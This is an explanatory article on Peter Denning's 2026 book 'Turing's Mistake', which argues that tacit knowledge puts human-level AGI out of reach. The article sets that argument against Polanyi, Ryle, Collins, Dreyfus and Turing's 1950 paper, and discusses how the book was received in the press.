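# Peter Denning's argument that human-like AGI may never be possible

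## What did Peter Denning claim about AGI in July 2026?

In July 2026 the academic publisher Taylor & Francis announced a short book in which Peter J. Denning, an American computer scientist, argues that computers may never reach human-level intelligence, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI). He says human intelligence rests on tacit knowledge, the things a person knows or can do but cannot fully put into words. Computers work only on encoded data and instructions, and Denning holds that tacit knowledge resists encoding. The announcement was headlined *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, and news sites reported it in Russian, Greek, Hebrew, Ukrainian and Chinese between 13 and 21 July.

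### The book and its author

Denning's book *Turing's Mistake: Escaping the Yoke of Unintelligent Machines*, published by Taylor & Francis, has a 2027 copyright date, but a German bookseller listed the paperback for about 28 July 2026. The title refers to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who in 1950 proposed an imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. Denning attributes to Turing the belief that intelligence can exist without a body, and therefore in software. Denning rejects both that belief and the use of the test to confirm intelligence.

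The seventh of the ten chapters is devoted to AGI, and its title, "The AGI Illusion", is much blunter than the publisher's headline. The six chapters before it are "Putting Intelligence to the Test", "Machines and Intelligence", "Technologies of AI", "Big Ideas in the AI Game", "Models and Trust" and "Limits on Language Machines". The eighth is "Machines and Mastery". The last two, "Agentic Intelligence" and "Escaping the Yoke", correspond to the part of the publisher's blurb about networks of AI agents and how people might resist them.

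Denning made his name in operating systems, the software that shares out a computer's resources among programs. The catalogue's biography of him lists virtual memory first. Virtual memory lets a program use more memory than the machine physically has by keeping only some of the program's pages (blocks of fixed size) in fast memory and fetching the others from disk when the program needs them. In early systems, when too many programs shared the fast memory, each could push out pages that another was about to need, and the computer would spend most of its time moving pages instead of computing. Engineers called this thrashing. Denning's solution, in a 1968 paper, was the working set, W(t, τ), which is the set of pages a program has used during the last τ units of its running time, up to the moment t. Thrashing stops if the system runs a program only when its whole working set fits in fast memory.

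Denning later worked on CSNET, a 1980s network that connected university computer science departments, and on the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing. He was the ACM's president from 1980 to 1982. His author page in the society's magazine, Communications of the ACM's *Peter J. Denning*, lists articles on AI including "The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence" and "The Smallness of Large Language Models". Denning is an authority on how computers work, but he earned most of that authority outside machine learning, so his argument about AGI has to be judged on its merits.

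### How firm is the claim?

The claim is stronger in some parts of the publicity than in others. The headline's wording, "may be forever out of reach", leaves open the possibility that someone will achieve human-like AGI. In the text below it, Taylor & Francis more firmly describes performance skill as an "insurmountable barrier" and puts the heading "The unbreachable barrier" over the passage on what Denning calls the representation problem, the need to encode anything a computer is to work on. Neither phrase is in quotation marks in the announcement, so both may be the publisher's words rather than Denning's.

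Denning's own quoted sentences are inconsistent about whether human-like AGI is impossible. "We are aliens across an uncrossable divide" is as absolute as anything the publisher wrote. On skilled performance, however, he says that "we do not know how to encode" the knowledge involved, and he admits that how people hold tacit knowledge "is largely a mystery". These gaps in present knowledge are a reason to doubt confident forecasts of AGI, but they do not prove that it cannot happen. The blurb on the bookseller's page for *Turing's Mistake* is similarly inconsistent: tacit knowledge "can never be known by machines", yet the seekers of AGI "have a long wait ahead", which leaves open the possibility that it will eventually arrive.

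Denning's argument seems to involve two claims. The weaker is that nobody knows how to give a machine the tacit knowledge that human intelligence needs, or has a promising place to start. The stronger is that no machine that works by computation could ever have that knowledge. The philosopher and computer scientist Rapaport drew a similar distinction in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), a reply to Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's earlier book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport objected that they had shown AGI to be practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, but not logically impossible. The headline of Denning's announcement requires only something like the weaker claim, but the words "never" and "uncrossable" require the stronger one, which is much harder to establish.

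Most translated and rewritten versions dropped the hedge. The Kyrgyz site K-News kept "may forever" in its Russian-language *Известный учёный-компьютерщик утверждает…* (2026). But InternetUA's Ukrainian headline was *ШІ ніколи не стане людиною* (2026), "AI will never become human". The headline of the Taiwanese TechNews article *圖靈假設一開始就錯了？* (2026) also said that AI can never master tacit knowledge, and the headline on the Chinese portal Sina, *科学家质疑图灵理论，称真正人类级AI无法实现* (2026), said that true human-level AI cannot be achieved. The body of the announcement contains language just as strong, but readers who saw only those three headlines would not know that the claim had also been hedged with "may".

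Denning's claim is also broader than the best-known scepticism within the field. Fortune (2026) reported from the January meeting at Davos that Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, expects that the language models behind today's leading systems will never reach humanlike intelligence. He wants a completely different approach. Denning's objection, if it holds, would apply to that approach too, because any program on a digital computer needs encoded data and instructions. At the same meeting, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, forecast "Nobel-level" scientific research by AI in several fields within two years.

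According to the blurb, a non-human machine intelligence is already emerging. Denning expects it to fall short of human general intelligence but still be capable of serious harm.

### AGI, neural networks and language models

Whether AGI is out of reach depends partly on how it is defined. In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, Bergmann and Downie (2024) define it as a hypothetical stage at which an AI system can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task. They add that academics have no consensus on what exactly would qualify. Some people think AGI has already arrived. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) disputed the claim, made in a *Nature* commentary, that current language models have enough breadth and depth across many domains to qualify by the standard that people apply to one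 another.

Denning equates AGI with human-level intelligence, which sounds close to IBM's definition, but he requires more than the broad and competent performance that satisfies the *Nature* commentators. He also wants the machine to know what its words mean, and the announcement's example of a robot violinist depends on whether the robot can grasp how a musician feels. A machine could therefore meet the commentators' standard and fail Denning's. Evidence about what machines can do bears directly on whether they have the abilities AGI requires, but only indirectly on whether they understand or feel.

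Denning's argument refers throughout to two kinds of technology. One is the neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit in the network multiplies its input numbers x₁ to xₙ by weights w₁ to wₙ, adds the results and another adjustable number b, and applies a simple function f to the sum. Its output is therefore f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. To train the network, engineers run it on examples, measure how far its answers are from the desired ones, and use an algorithm to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Repeating this many times tunes the network to a task without anyone writing rules for it.

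A large language model, or LLM, is a very large neural network trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a passage of text. Its developers then train it further to give useful answers, for instance on sample conversations and on ratings of its replies. Denning names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and says that such models "only manipulate words". These models write fluently, but the essay *Jagged Intelligence* in The Yale Review points out that systems which have beaten people at advanced mathematics problems have also failed at elementary-school ones, and have answered a question perfectly in one wording while struggling with it in another.

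A neural network's weights are numbers learned from examples, so the network can pick up a regularity that no person ever stated. This complicates any argument based on what people can and cannot put into words. According to the announcement, Denning expects neural networks to form tacit knowledge of their own, which humans will be unable to understand, but he denies that it could be human tacit knowledge.

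### What tacit knowledge is

The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). *AI can't have tacit knowledge*, an essay by Akileish R for the software company Zoho (2026), opens with the same line. Polanyi's standard example is that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how. He argued that in skilled perception and action we attend *from* some things *to* others, such as from the features to the face, or from the movements of the fingers to the music. Pianists who switch their attention to their fingers may no longer be able to play.

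Polanyi gave an older example, riding a bicycle, in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A rider who begins to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve pushes the bicycle upright again. For a given angle of tilt, the curvature of the path must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a rider going twice as fast needs a quarter of the curvature. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it does not help a beginner stay on. The rider's knowledge is tacit even though a physicist can write down at least part of what the rider is doing.

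For Polanyi, tacit knowledge is what the knower cannot tell. Taylor & Francis, summarising Denning, adds that it also cannot be "captured in any symbolic form that machines can process". On that definition, machines cannot have tacit knowledge, but it is no longer obvious that riding a bicycle or recognising a face is an example of it. Someone would have to show, case by case, that no machine can encode what people cannot tell.

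The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle had approached the matter differently. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he argued that knowing *how* to do something does not reduce to knowing *that* a statement is true. If acting intelligently always meant first consulting a true statement and then applying it, the consulting would have to be done intelligently too, since one can do it badly, for example by picking an irrelevant statement. That would require consulting a further statement, and so on without end, so nobody would ever act. Ryle concluded that some intelligent action comes before any statement of how to do it. A wit, for example, can make good jokes and judge other people's without being able to cite the rules for them.

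Denning's terms are close to Ryle's. He contrasts "know how", the embodied knowledge that produces a skilled outcome, with "know what", descriptions of that outcome, which a computer can often store. But Ryle's regress argument is about people and the statements they consult. It shows that skill cannot consist only of a list of propositions. It does not show whether a machine could acquire skill without consulting propositions.

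In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, identified three reasons why some knowledge goes unstated and named a kind of tacit knowledge after each.

**Relational** tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but have not, because they are keeping a secret, do not realise that the listener lacks it, or have not noticed that it matters. Collins had seen this in the early 1970s among physicists trying to copy a new type of laser. No team managed it from published articles alone, and the teams that succeeded had been in touch with a laboratory where the laser already worked. Some of what they needed to know was mundane, such as the length of an electrical lead.

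**Somatic** tacit knowledge is held in the body, and the usual example is balancing on a bicycle. People cannot ride by following Polanyi's rule because their brains are too slow to apply it. Collins suggested that a rider might manage by calculation on a small moon with very weak gravity, where a bicycle would topple slowly. This is a limit of human bodies and brains, and a machine built differently need not share it.

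**Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals get it by living in one. Balancing a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding it through traffic also takes collective knowledge. The rider has to know what a driver's glance means and how far people bend the written rules, and both vary between cities and change over time. Collins regarded this as the kind of tacit knowledge that machines have no evident way to acquire, because they would have to be brought up in a community and kept up to date by it. *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026), by a linguist and a biologist, takes a similar view, calling human intelligence "social, embodied and collective".

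### Denning's five domains

Denning names five domains of tacit knowledge that he says "elude machine learning". He sorts this knowledge by the area of life in which it appears, while Collins sorts it by why it goes unsaid, so their categories do not correspond one to one. The announcement does not mention Collins, Polanyi or Ryle, and the matching below is an interpretation.

| Denning's domain | Nearest of Collins's kinds | Grounds for the match |
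|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Relational and collective | Nobody bothers to state that a dropped cup falls; what counts as a sensible thing to do varies with the society |
| Daily interaction with people and surroundings | Collective for people, somatic for surroundings | When to interrupt a speaker is a matter of custom; how to walk on ice is a matter of balance |
| Feelings and perceptions | Somatic, in part | Telling two faces apart is a bodily ability; what an emotion feels like may not be knowledge in Collins's sense |
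| Performance skills | Mainly somatic, partly collective | Controlling a bow takes a trained arm; playing in good style takes a musical community |
| Social and historical culture | Mainly collective | Norms and moods live in a community's practice, though much history is already in writing |

People have tried harder to write down common sense than any other kind of knowledge. In the 1980s the AI researcher Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a database of everyday facts, and after 40 years of work it held 25 million entries. Denning observes that this was still not enough background to turn expert systems, programs that reason from specialists' stated knowledge, into experts. He takes Cyc to have confirmed that much expertise does not take the form of propositions. In Collins's terms, Cyc was an attempt to turn relational knowledge into explicit knowledge. Its shortfall is good evidence that typing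 in facts is not the way to give a machine common sense, but weaker evidence about what was missing. The missing knowledge might have been somatic or collective, or there might have been too much of it to type.

Denning uses a violinist to illustrate performance skill, but the example includes one claim about skill and another about experience. He argues that a virtuoso cannot tell a pupil how to produce beautiful music. He also argues that a robot, even one able to observe and imitate skilled players, could not grasp how the musician feels while playing, because it has no biological body. A robot that played superbly and felt nothing would be a counterexample to the claim that such skill cannot pass to machines, but it would not refute the claim about feeling. The announcement also describes intuition, gut feeling, spontaneous creativity and imagination as tacit, without assigning them to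 any of the five domains.

If Collins is right about the three kinds, some of the domains support Denning's argument better than others. Performance skill and perception would be hard for people to teach by description, but not necessarily hard for machines to acquire. The argument would rest mainly on culture, dealings with other people, and whatever part of common sense depends on belonging to a society. Collins's view is still unfavorable to AI. The book blogger quippe, in *The Blurb On The Back*, summarized a book by Collins on AI as arguing that the Singularity, the moment when machines outrun human intelligence, is not at hand, but that people are in danger of believing it is and surrendering to "stupid" machines. Denning's subtitle expresses much the same worry.

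### How the book was received

The publisher's catalogue carries three endorsements for Denning, none from an AI researcher. They are from Ron Kaufman, a bestselling author on customer service; George West, a retired World Bank executive; and Fred Disque, a retired oral surgeon.

Much of the July coverage repeated the announcement, which shows that the claim spread but not that anyone had checked it. InternetUA, which credits the news agency RBC-Ukraine, covers the five domains, Cyc and the violinist in the publisher's order but states the conclusions more firmly. Denning warns that reliably aligning machines with human intentions *may* be impossible, while InternetUA reports that it *becomes* impossible. Mavraganis (2026), writing for HuffPost Greece in *Το λάθος του Άλαν Τούρινγκ*, shifted the emphasis from AGI to "the real danger" from AI.

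Two signed articles included some judgement of the argument. In *Has AI been chasing the wrong dream since Alan Turing?*, a review in Digital Journal, the science writer Sandle (2026) credits Turing with a brilliant question for the early age of computing and Denning with a different one for the present: "what parts of human intelligence should not be mistaken for computation?" This framing is sympathetic to the book and assumes that some parts are not computation, which a critic would dispute. Avi Blizovsky was more careful on the Israeli science site Hayadan. The summary above Blizovsky's *האם בינה מלאכותית ברמה אנושית תישאר מחוץ להישג יד?* (2026), "Will human-level AI remain out of reach?", describes the claim as a thesis from a new book, not an experimental finding that AGI is impossible.

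Supposed replies from AI researchers also circulated, but they are unreliable. A second item on the Chinese portal, Sina's *82岁美国计算机科学家彼得·J·丹宁称真正人类级AI不可实现* (2026), divides scientists into pessimists, optimists and a middle camp, and attributes to Ilya Sutskever the view that Denning underestimates what neuroscience and machine learning could do together. It calls Sutskever OpenAI's chief scientist, a post he left in 2024, and gives no occasion or publication for the remark. It also wrongly places the start of Cyc at Stanford University; Lenat began the project at a research consortium in Texas.

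In Holistic News' *When the Machine Speaks Well but Still Does Not Know*, Mariusz Martynelis paired the announcement of Denning's argument with a paper in the journal *AI & Society* that was not written as a reply to it. In the paper, researchers at Cardiff Metropolitan University, University College London and Cardiff University identify 13 fundamental weaknesses of large language models. One is a "response imperative", the tendency to produce an answer whether or not there is a reliable basis for one. They argue that people learn through upbringing and education to judge whether information is credible and to admit when they do not know. Martynelis concludes that scaling up language models brings AGI no closer. The researchers, as he acknowledges, are more cautious, and ask how people can recognise the limits of these systems before mistaking fluent language for expertise.

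## How does the argument work, and how did Denning arrive at it?

Denning's argument starts from a fact about how computers work and ends with a limit on what they can ever do. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, presents it in scattered quotations, which fit together as five steps:

1. A computer can work only with data and instructions in a physical encoding.
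2. People cannot put their tacit knowledge into words.
3. What people cannot put into words, nobody can encode for a computer.
4. Human-level intelligence depends on tacit knowledge.
5. So no computer can reach human-level intelligence.

The numbering is a reconstruction. The first three steps make up what Denning calls the representation problem. The third is easy to miss because the announcement includes it in the definition of tacit knowledge. The conclusion follows from the first four steps if "tacit knowledge" means the same thing throughout. Denning expects neural networks to develop tacit knowledge of their own, so the fourth step has to mean human tacit knowledge. Otherwise a machine might become as intelligent as a person by relying on its own tacit knowledge.

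### What Denning offers in support

**Computers need encodings.** Hardly anyone disputes this. A computer's memory consists of physical states, such as electric charges, that stand for 0s and 1s, and the processor responds to nothing else. Neural networks also rely on encodings, since their weights and training examples are stored as numbers. But the principle doesn't specify how the encoding is produced. A programmer can type in a rule, or a training algorithm can adjust the weights until the network behaves as required.

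**People cannot state what they know.** Denning's best evidence comes from expert systems, whose builders questioned specialists and tried to turn their answers into rules. In *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019), Denning and the computer scientist Ted Lewis wrote that getting experts to explain their expertise was "often an impossible task". But they also described a successful program, XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed in 1980 to work out which configuration of a VAX computer would meet a customer's requirements. By 1986 it was saving the manufacturer an estimated $25 million a year. Some expertise can evidently be written as rules, and how much varies from job to job.

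People can sometimes make a tacit assumption explicit once they notice it. In "Can Machines Be in Language?", a 2024 column in Communications of the ACM, Denning and the philosopher B. Scot Rousse describe how people uncover hidden assumptions by asking each other why they said or did something. People often react to such a discovery by saying "that's obvious", although it was not obvious a moment earlier. But Denning thinks nobody can state the whole background, because each assumption rests on earlier conversations, which rest on still earlier ones, in a pattern he calls "endless and fractal". This is a good reason to think nobody could write everything down, but a weaker reason to think that any particular item is impossible to write down.

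**Denning claims that nobody can encode what people cannot say.** He supports this step the least. The violinist who cannot tell a pupil how to play beautifully is an example of knowledge that resists description, but it does not show that a machine could not store that knowledge in some other form. Denning and Rousse say that a person can demonstrate a performance skill but that it cannot be "decomposed to bits", because it lies deep in the brain, nerves and muscles, so that nobody can separate experts' bodies from their expertise. But being in the body does not by itself prevent something from being recorded. An electrocardiogram, for example, records the heart's electrical activity.

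Denning also supports this step by admitting that how people hold tacit knowledge "is largely a mystery". He adds in the announcement that nobody knows what to look for or measure in the body to find it. If so, no engineer can now copy a violinist's skill by measuring the violinist's body. There may still be something to measure, or another way for a machine to get the skill.

**Human intelligence depends on tacit knowledge.** Denning's examples are mostly about conversation. Listeners use context to tell whether a speaker is sarcastic or sincere, angry or teasing, and speakers use it to choose between tact and humour. Few people would deny that human intelligence works this way, but the argument requires the stronger claim that no machine could do the same things by other means.

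### The argument about language models

In their 2024 column, Denning and Rousse gave the most detailed version of the argument as it applies to language models. Developers refine a language model with human ratings, which a second network learns to predict. Denning and Rousse say that even after this training, the model still only infers the most likely text in response to a prompt.

They then consider whether such a machine could infer the unstated background that gives human conversation its meaning. The machine has only written texts to infer from, and people are generally unaware of their tacit knowledge and cannot write about it. It therefore "seems unlikely" to them that a model can infer what nobody has written or recorded. This argument is about what one can expect from written texts and does not prove that such inference is impossible.

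The argument is weakest in assuming that if people cannot write *about* something, their writing contains no evidence of it. English speakers say "a lovely little old table" and hardly ever "an old little lovely table", but few of them could state the rule. A model can pick up the pattern from what people write, even if nobody describes it. Denning and Rousse come close to conceding this. They write that language models "reveal striking new regularities in our use of language", and they ask whether a model's inferences are creations or just revelations of "what was hidden in the data". If text can contain regularities that nobody has noticed, they may include some tacit knowledge.

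The argument is stronger for knowledge that is rarely written down. A library of books about the violin may contain very little about how a good player's bow pressure changes during a single note. Denning and Rousse also point out that many people's circumstances prevent them from expressing themselves, so their knowledge never gets into the texts. This is a serious objection to the claim that language models will soon contain all human knowledge.

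So far the argument applies only to AI that learns from text, and a machine might also learn from video, sensors or its own attempts at a task. Denning and Rousse cover those cases by extending the argument to all data. They say that "tacit knowledge cannot be recorded", so inference from recorded data is unlikely to reveal it. Their reason in the case of text was that people cannot write about what they are unaware of knowing. That reason does not apply to a camera or a motion sensor, which can record things that the person being recorded has never noticed.

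Much of the column is about commitment and care rather than knowledge. Denning and Rousse argue that making a promise means taking on an obligation to another person, and that breaking it damages the relationship. A language model can record what two people agreed, but it cannot commit itself to anything, and if it causes damage people blame its designers. They also write that machines "do not and cannot care". If true, these claims would mean that a machine could not take part in human life as a person does, but they would not show that it lacked knowledge of how promises work, or that such knowledge is hard to encode.

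### How the argument developed

Denning took much of this view from critics of the AI of the 1970s and 1980s, which ran on rules that programmers wrote. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), the most important of these critics, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, argued in a 1972 book that such systems would fail because a skilled person's know-how belongs to a body in a particular situation, and no set of rules can express it.

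In *Will Machines Ever Think?*, Denning (1986) reviewed a later book by Dreyfus and his brother Stuart. The brothers described five levels of skill: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. In Denning's example of writing, novices keep looking up grammar rules, while experts can plan large works in their heads and notice at once when an editor has changed a single word. The Dreyfuses argued that rules belong to the lowest levels and that experts recall whole patterns, so an ordinary computer, which is good at rules, was unlikely to get much beyond competence.

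Chess soon provided a test of that prediction. In a 1986 column, Denning wrote that programs searching four moves ahead might be formidable players "but they are not masters". Four years later, in *Is Thinking Computable?*, Denning (1990) reported that computers were playing at grandmaster level, but that almost nobody credited them with insight, because they worked by brute-force search. The programs may have lacked insight, but the Dreyfuses had predicted a limit on performance. In chess at least, a machine reached expert level without working as human experts do. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the result is weak evidence about conversation or culture.

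The 1986 column also drew on *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, by the computer scientist Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean government minister. They held that a computer processes symbols without regard to their meaning, whereas people interpret everything they meet. Denning has kept this contrast ever since, but in 1986 he was much less sure that it ruled out thinking machines. The Dreyfuses had allowed that computers of another design might succeed, and a third book in the review, by the engineer James Albus, proposed a machine, modelled on the nervous system, that would learn skills by being taught. Denning found all this exciting, and ended by suggesting that ordinary computers might never think, "but maybe another kind" would.

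In *Blindness in Designing Intelligent Systems* (1988), Denning followed Winograd and Flores in taking from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger a distinction between action and description. In action, people respond to events without conscious thought. A description is an observer's account of what they did, and it always leaves something out. The rules in an expert system are descriptions, which is why such systems fail in situations their designers did not foresee.

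Denning's example was a robot that has to hit home runs. A designer who thinks in terms of description will have the robot calculate the ball's path and then the right swing. Professional batters don't describe hitting that way; they say things like "the ball was just hanging in the air", which is useless as an instruction. Denning's solution was to build a robot that swings at pitches, watches its own performance and gains experience until it hits home runs regularly. He noted that researchers were already making progress in speech recognition by showing machines examples of speech instead of looking for rules.

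This answers the third step of Denning's current argument. The batters cannot say what they know, but the robot learns to hit the ball anyway. It may not learn what batters know, and it certainly need not feel what they feel. But in 1988 Denning treated the batters' inability to describe what they know as a reason to build machines that learn, and he did not present it as a limit on machines in general.

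By 1990 he was more doubtful. He wrote that thinking comes before words, and that machines that people program "inside language" seem unable to act outside it. He also borrowed from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela the idea that every observer interprets the world through a particular culture, history and set of values. He argued from this that no algorithm could capture consciousness, because an algorithm is a fixed interpretation.

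The 2019 article with Lewis, which ranked AI systems by how much they could learn, made the argument more social. Denning and Lewis again cited Maturana and Varela, this time for the view that thought arises as living things coordinate their actions. They added that much of what people think they know is spread across their social networks, and that people recall it by interacting with others. They concluded that neither software alone nor even "biologically constructed machines" would be enough for general intelligence. This goes beyond the objection that computers lack bodies, since a machine with a biological body would still need a community.

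Three years later, *The context problem in artificial intelligence* (Denning and Arquilla, 2022) added Dreyfus's point about relevance, that even experts who can state their rules cannot say how they know when a rule applies. The 2024 column extended the argument to language models. In *Three AI Futures* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Denning described the difficulty more cautiously, as knowledge that "we do not know how to describe, measure, and represent" for a computer.

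Dreyfus, Winograd and Flores were criticising systems built from written rules, and in the 1980s Denning saw learning as a promising alternative. Later he applied their criticism to machines that learn. In the column with Rousse, he justifies this by arguing that trained networks, like the older programs, store only the knowledge that "rules, algorithms, and data" give them. That is true, but the data may still give a network knowledge that people cannot put into words.

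### The two steps open to dispute

The step from "cannot be said" to "cannot be encoded" follows almost by definition if encoding means writing a description. But computers need only physical states that they can process, and the weights of a trained network are such states, even though nobody wrote them as a description of anything. To rule out a machine with a violinist's skill, Denning would have to show that no set of stored numbers could produce that skill, however those numbers were obtained.

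Some philosophers already use the term "tacit knowledge" for what networks learn. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Denning defines tacit knowledge to exclude anything a machine could process, so Budding's argument does not refute him. But Denning's definition alone cannot settle whether human-like AGI is possible, because a machine might lack tacit knowledge in his sense and have something else that serves the same function.

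The move from "we do not know how" to "it cannot be done" is also open to dispute. Rapaport argues in *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of the "yes" side of a planned debate book, that computability is a logical or mathematical notion. Only a logical or mathematical argument could therefore prove that some part of thinking is not computable, and no such argument has won general acceptance. Without such a proof, Denning has no grounds for words like "never", though the lack of one does not make human-level AI possible, let alone likely.

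Denning's admission that tacit knowledge is a mystery matters most if engineers must understand a skill before a machine can have it. But the designer of the 1988 baseball robot did not need to know what batters know. And if Denning is right that nobody has any idea what to measure, there is no basis for saying that tacit knowledge cannot be measured.

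## Did Turing make the mistake that Denning attributes to him?

The title of Denning's book refers to two claims that he attributes to Turing and considers mistaken: that intelligence can exist without a body, and that an imitation game can confirm it. In *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, Denning says that "our acquiescence to these claims" led to today's "AI mess". Turing's 1950 paper comes close to the first claim but is more guarded about the second.

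### Why Turing replaced the question

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with the question "Can machines think?", which Turing immediately dropped. He thought it absurd to answer the question from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think", because that would amount to taking an opinion poll. He proposed a game instead. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who sends both typed questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

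Later in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. People often mistake this forecast for the rule of the test. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a "personal" version of the game, points out that the forecast is separate from the criterion, which compares how often interrogators go wrong with and without the machine.

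Denning has some grounds for saying that Turing meant the game to confirm intelligence, since Turing called it "our criterion for 'thinking'". Turing granted that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would lose the game, but he saw no need to worry about that if a machine played well. A pass would therefore be evidence that a machine thinks, even though a failure would not show that it can't.

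But Turing also called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", so he can hardly have believed that he had found a way to confirm its answer. Rapaport, in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), reads the imitation game as a way of making a judgement about intelligence, not as a test of it. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in Jack Copeland's introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, said that Turing had meant the paper less as philosophy than "as propaganda", to make people take seriously what computers might do.

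### Did Turing think that intelligence needs no body?

On the whole, Turing did make this mistake. He liked the imitation game because it drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". The interrogator could not see, touch or hear the players, and Turing saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. He also did not care what the machine was made of. Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a computer was entirely mechanical, and Turing argued that any digital computer with enough storage and speed can do whatever another can. He concluded that the use of electricity by both computers and nervous systems has no theoretical importance. This part of the paper best supports Denning's reading.

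Turing did allow that a body makes some difference. He discussed the objection that a machine could never enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought it would be idiotic to build one that did, but he took the objection seriously because this inability would contribute to others, such as the difficulty of friendship between a person and a machine. He also guessed that most of the brain's storage holds visual impressions, and he based his estimate of the memory needed for the game on playing "against a blind man".

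Turing's plan for building the machine was also less bookish than Denning's criticism suggests. He estimated that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years, might write the whole program by hand, and he wanted a quicker method. He suggested programming a machine to resemble a child's mind and then educating it. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely to. Turing added that these definitions of punishment and reward "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". He had tried the method on one simple machine, without much success.

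Turing thought that rewards and punishments would carry too little information on their own, so the teacher would also need to give the machine instructions in some language. He said the machine could not go to an ordinary school because the other children would make fun of it, but he thought it could do without legs or eyes. He cited Helen Keller, the American writer who became highly educated despite losing her sight and hearing in infancy. But Keller had a body and learned language through touch, so her case does not show that a mind could develop without a body.

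At the end of the paper, Turing considered two ways to begin. Researchers could start with an abstract activity such as chess, or they could give the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought researchers should try both. Turing therefore held that a machine could be intelligent without a humanlike body, but he did not insist that it learn without access to the physical world. He had hoped to avoid the kind of labour done by Cyc's builders, who typed in facts by hand.

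### Polanyi's objection and Turing's reply

Denning's argument about tacit knowledge resembles one that Turing heard from Polanyi in person. On 27 October 1949 the philosophy department at the University of Manchester held a discussion on minds and machines. Those present included Turing, Polanyi, the mathematician Max Newman, the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the physiologist J. Z. Young. In *Michael Polanyi*, Blum (2010) published the notes that Polanyi prepared for the discussion.

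Polanyi relied mainly on theorems in mathematical logic, but he also made a less technical argument about judgement. He argued that no set of rules can settle how to apply those rules to every case, because that would take a further rule, which someone would then have to apply. Reformers in France and Switzerland had tried to make judges apply the law without discretion, but a system of interpretation had grown up around the legal codes anyway. Polanyi quoted the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that judgement is a talent people must practise and nobody can teach. He concluded that a faculty "that cannot be taught" cannot be put into a machine either.

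This is almost the same as Denning's step from "people cannot say it" to "nobody can encode it", and it has the same weakness. If people develop judgement by practising, a machine might too, but Polanyi does not consider that possibility in his notes.

According to the minutes that Copeland edited as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Polanyi said in the discussion that a machine is fully specifiable and a mind is not. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He added that discovering the program inside even quite a simple machine would be impossible, so the failure to find one in the brain proves nothing. Polanyi answered that accepting someone as a person means accepting that some of their functions are unspecified. Wolfe Mays, who attended, later objected that Turing was equating the mind with the brain, whereas Polanyi had called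 only the mind unspecifiable. In Blum's reading, both men agreed that thought is more than mathematics, but Turing wanted to find as much mathematical procedure in it as he could, while Polanyi wanted to describe what was left over.

The minutes also cast doubt on the announcement's statement that Turing's stance reflected what scientists of the time believed. Jefferson accepted that breathing is mechanical, "but not 'Mind'". Dorothy Emmet, the philosopher who organised the event, thought the vital difference was that a machine is not conscious. Young complained that in brain research "no one knows just what to measure", which is close to what Denning now says about tacit knowledge.

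A year later Turing answered a similar objection in print, which he called "the argument from informality of behaviour". The argument is that nobody can write rules telling a person what to do in every situation. One rule might be to stop at a red traffic light and another to go at a green one, but a faulty signal might show both. Stopping may seem safest, but it could cause difficulty later. Turing agreed with this, but disagreed with the conclusion some people drew from it, that human beings cannot be machines.

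His reason was that people call two different things rules. "Rules of conduct" are instructions that a person can be aware of and act on, such as stopping at red lights. "Laws of behaviour" are laws of nature that apply to a person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". A person with no complete set of rules of conduct might still obey laws of behaviour, and so be a kind of machine. Turing thought we could never be sure that we had searched enough to say that no such laws exist. He had written a short program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer a new number.

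In these terms, Denning's violinist cannot state the rules of conduct for playing beautifully, but the violinist's brain and arms may still follow laws that a computer could imitate. Turing's reply therefore undermines the stronger version of Denning's claim, that no computer could ever have such knowledge, much more than the weaker version, that nobody knows how to give it to one. Turing's own example suggests that the laws could exist and still be almost impossible to discover by watching. He counted on education to get around that difficulty, since he expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it.

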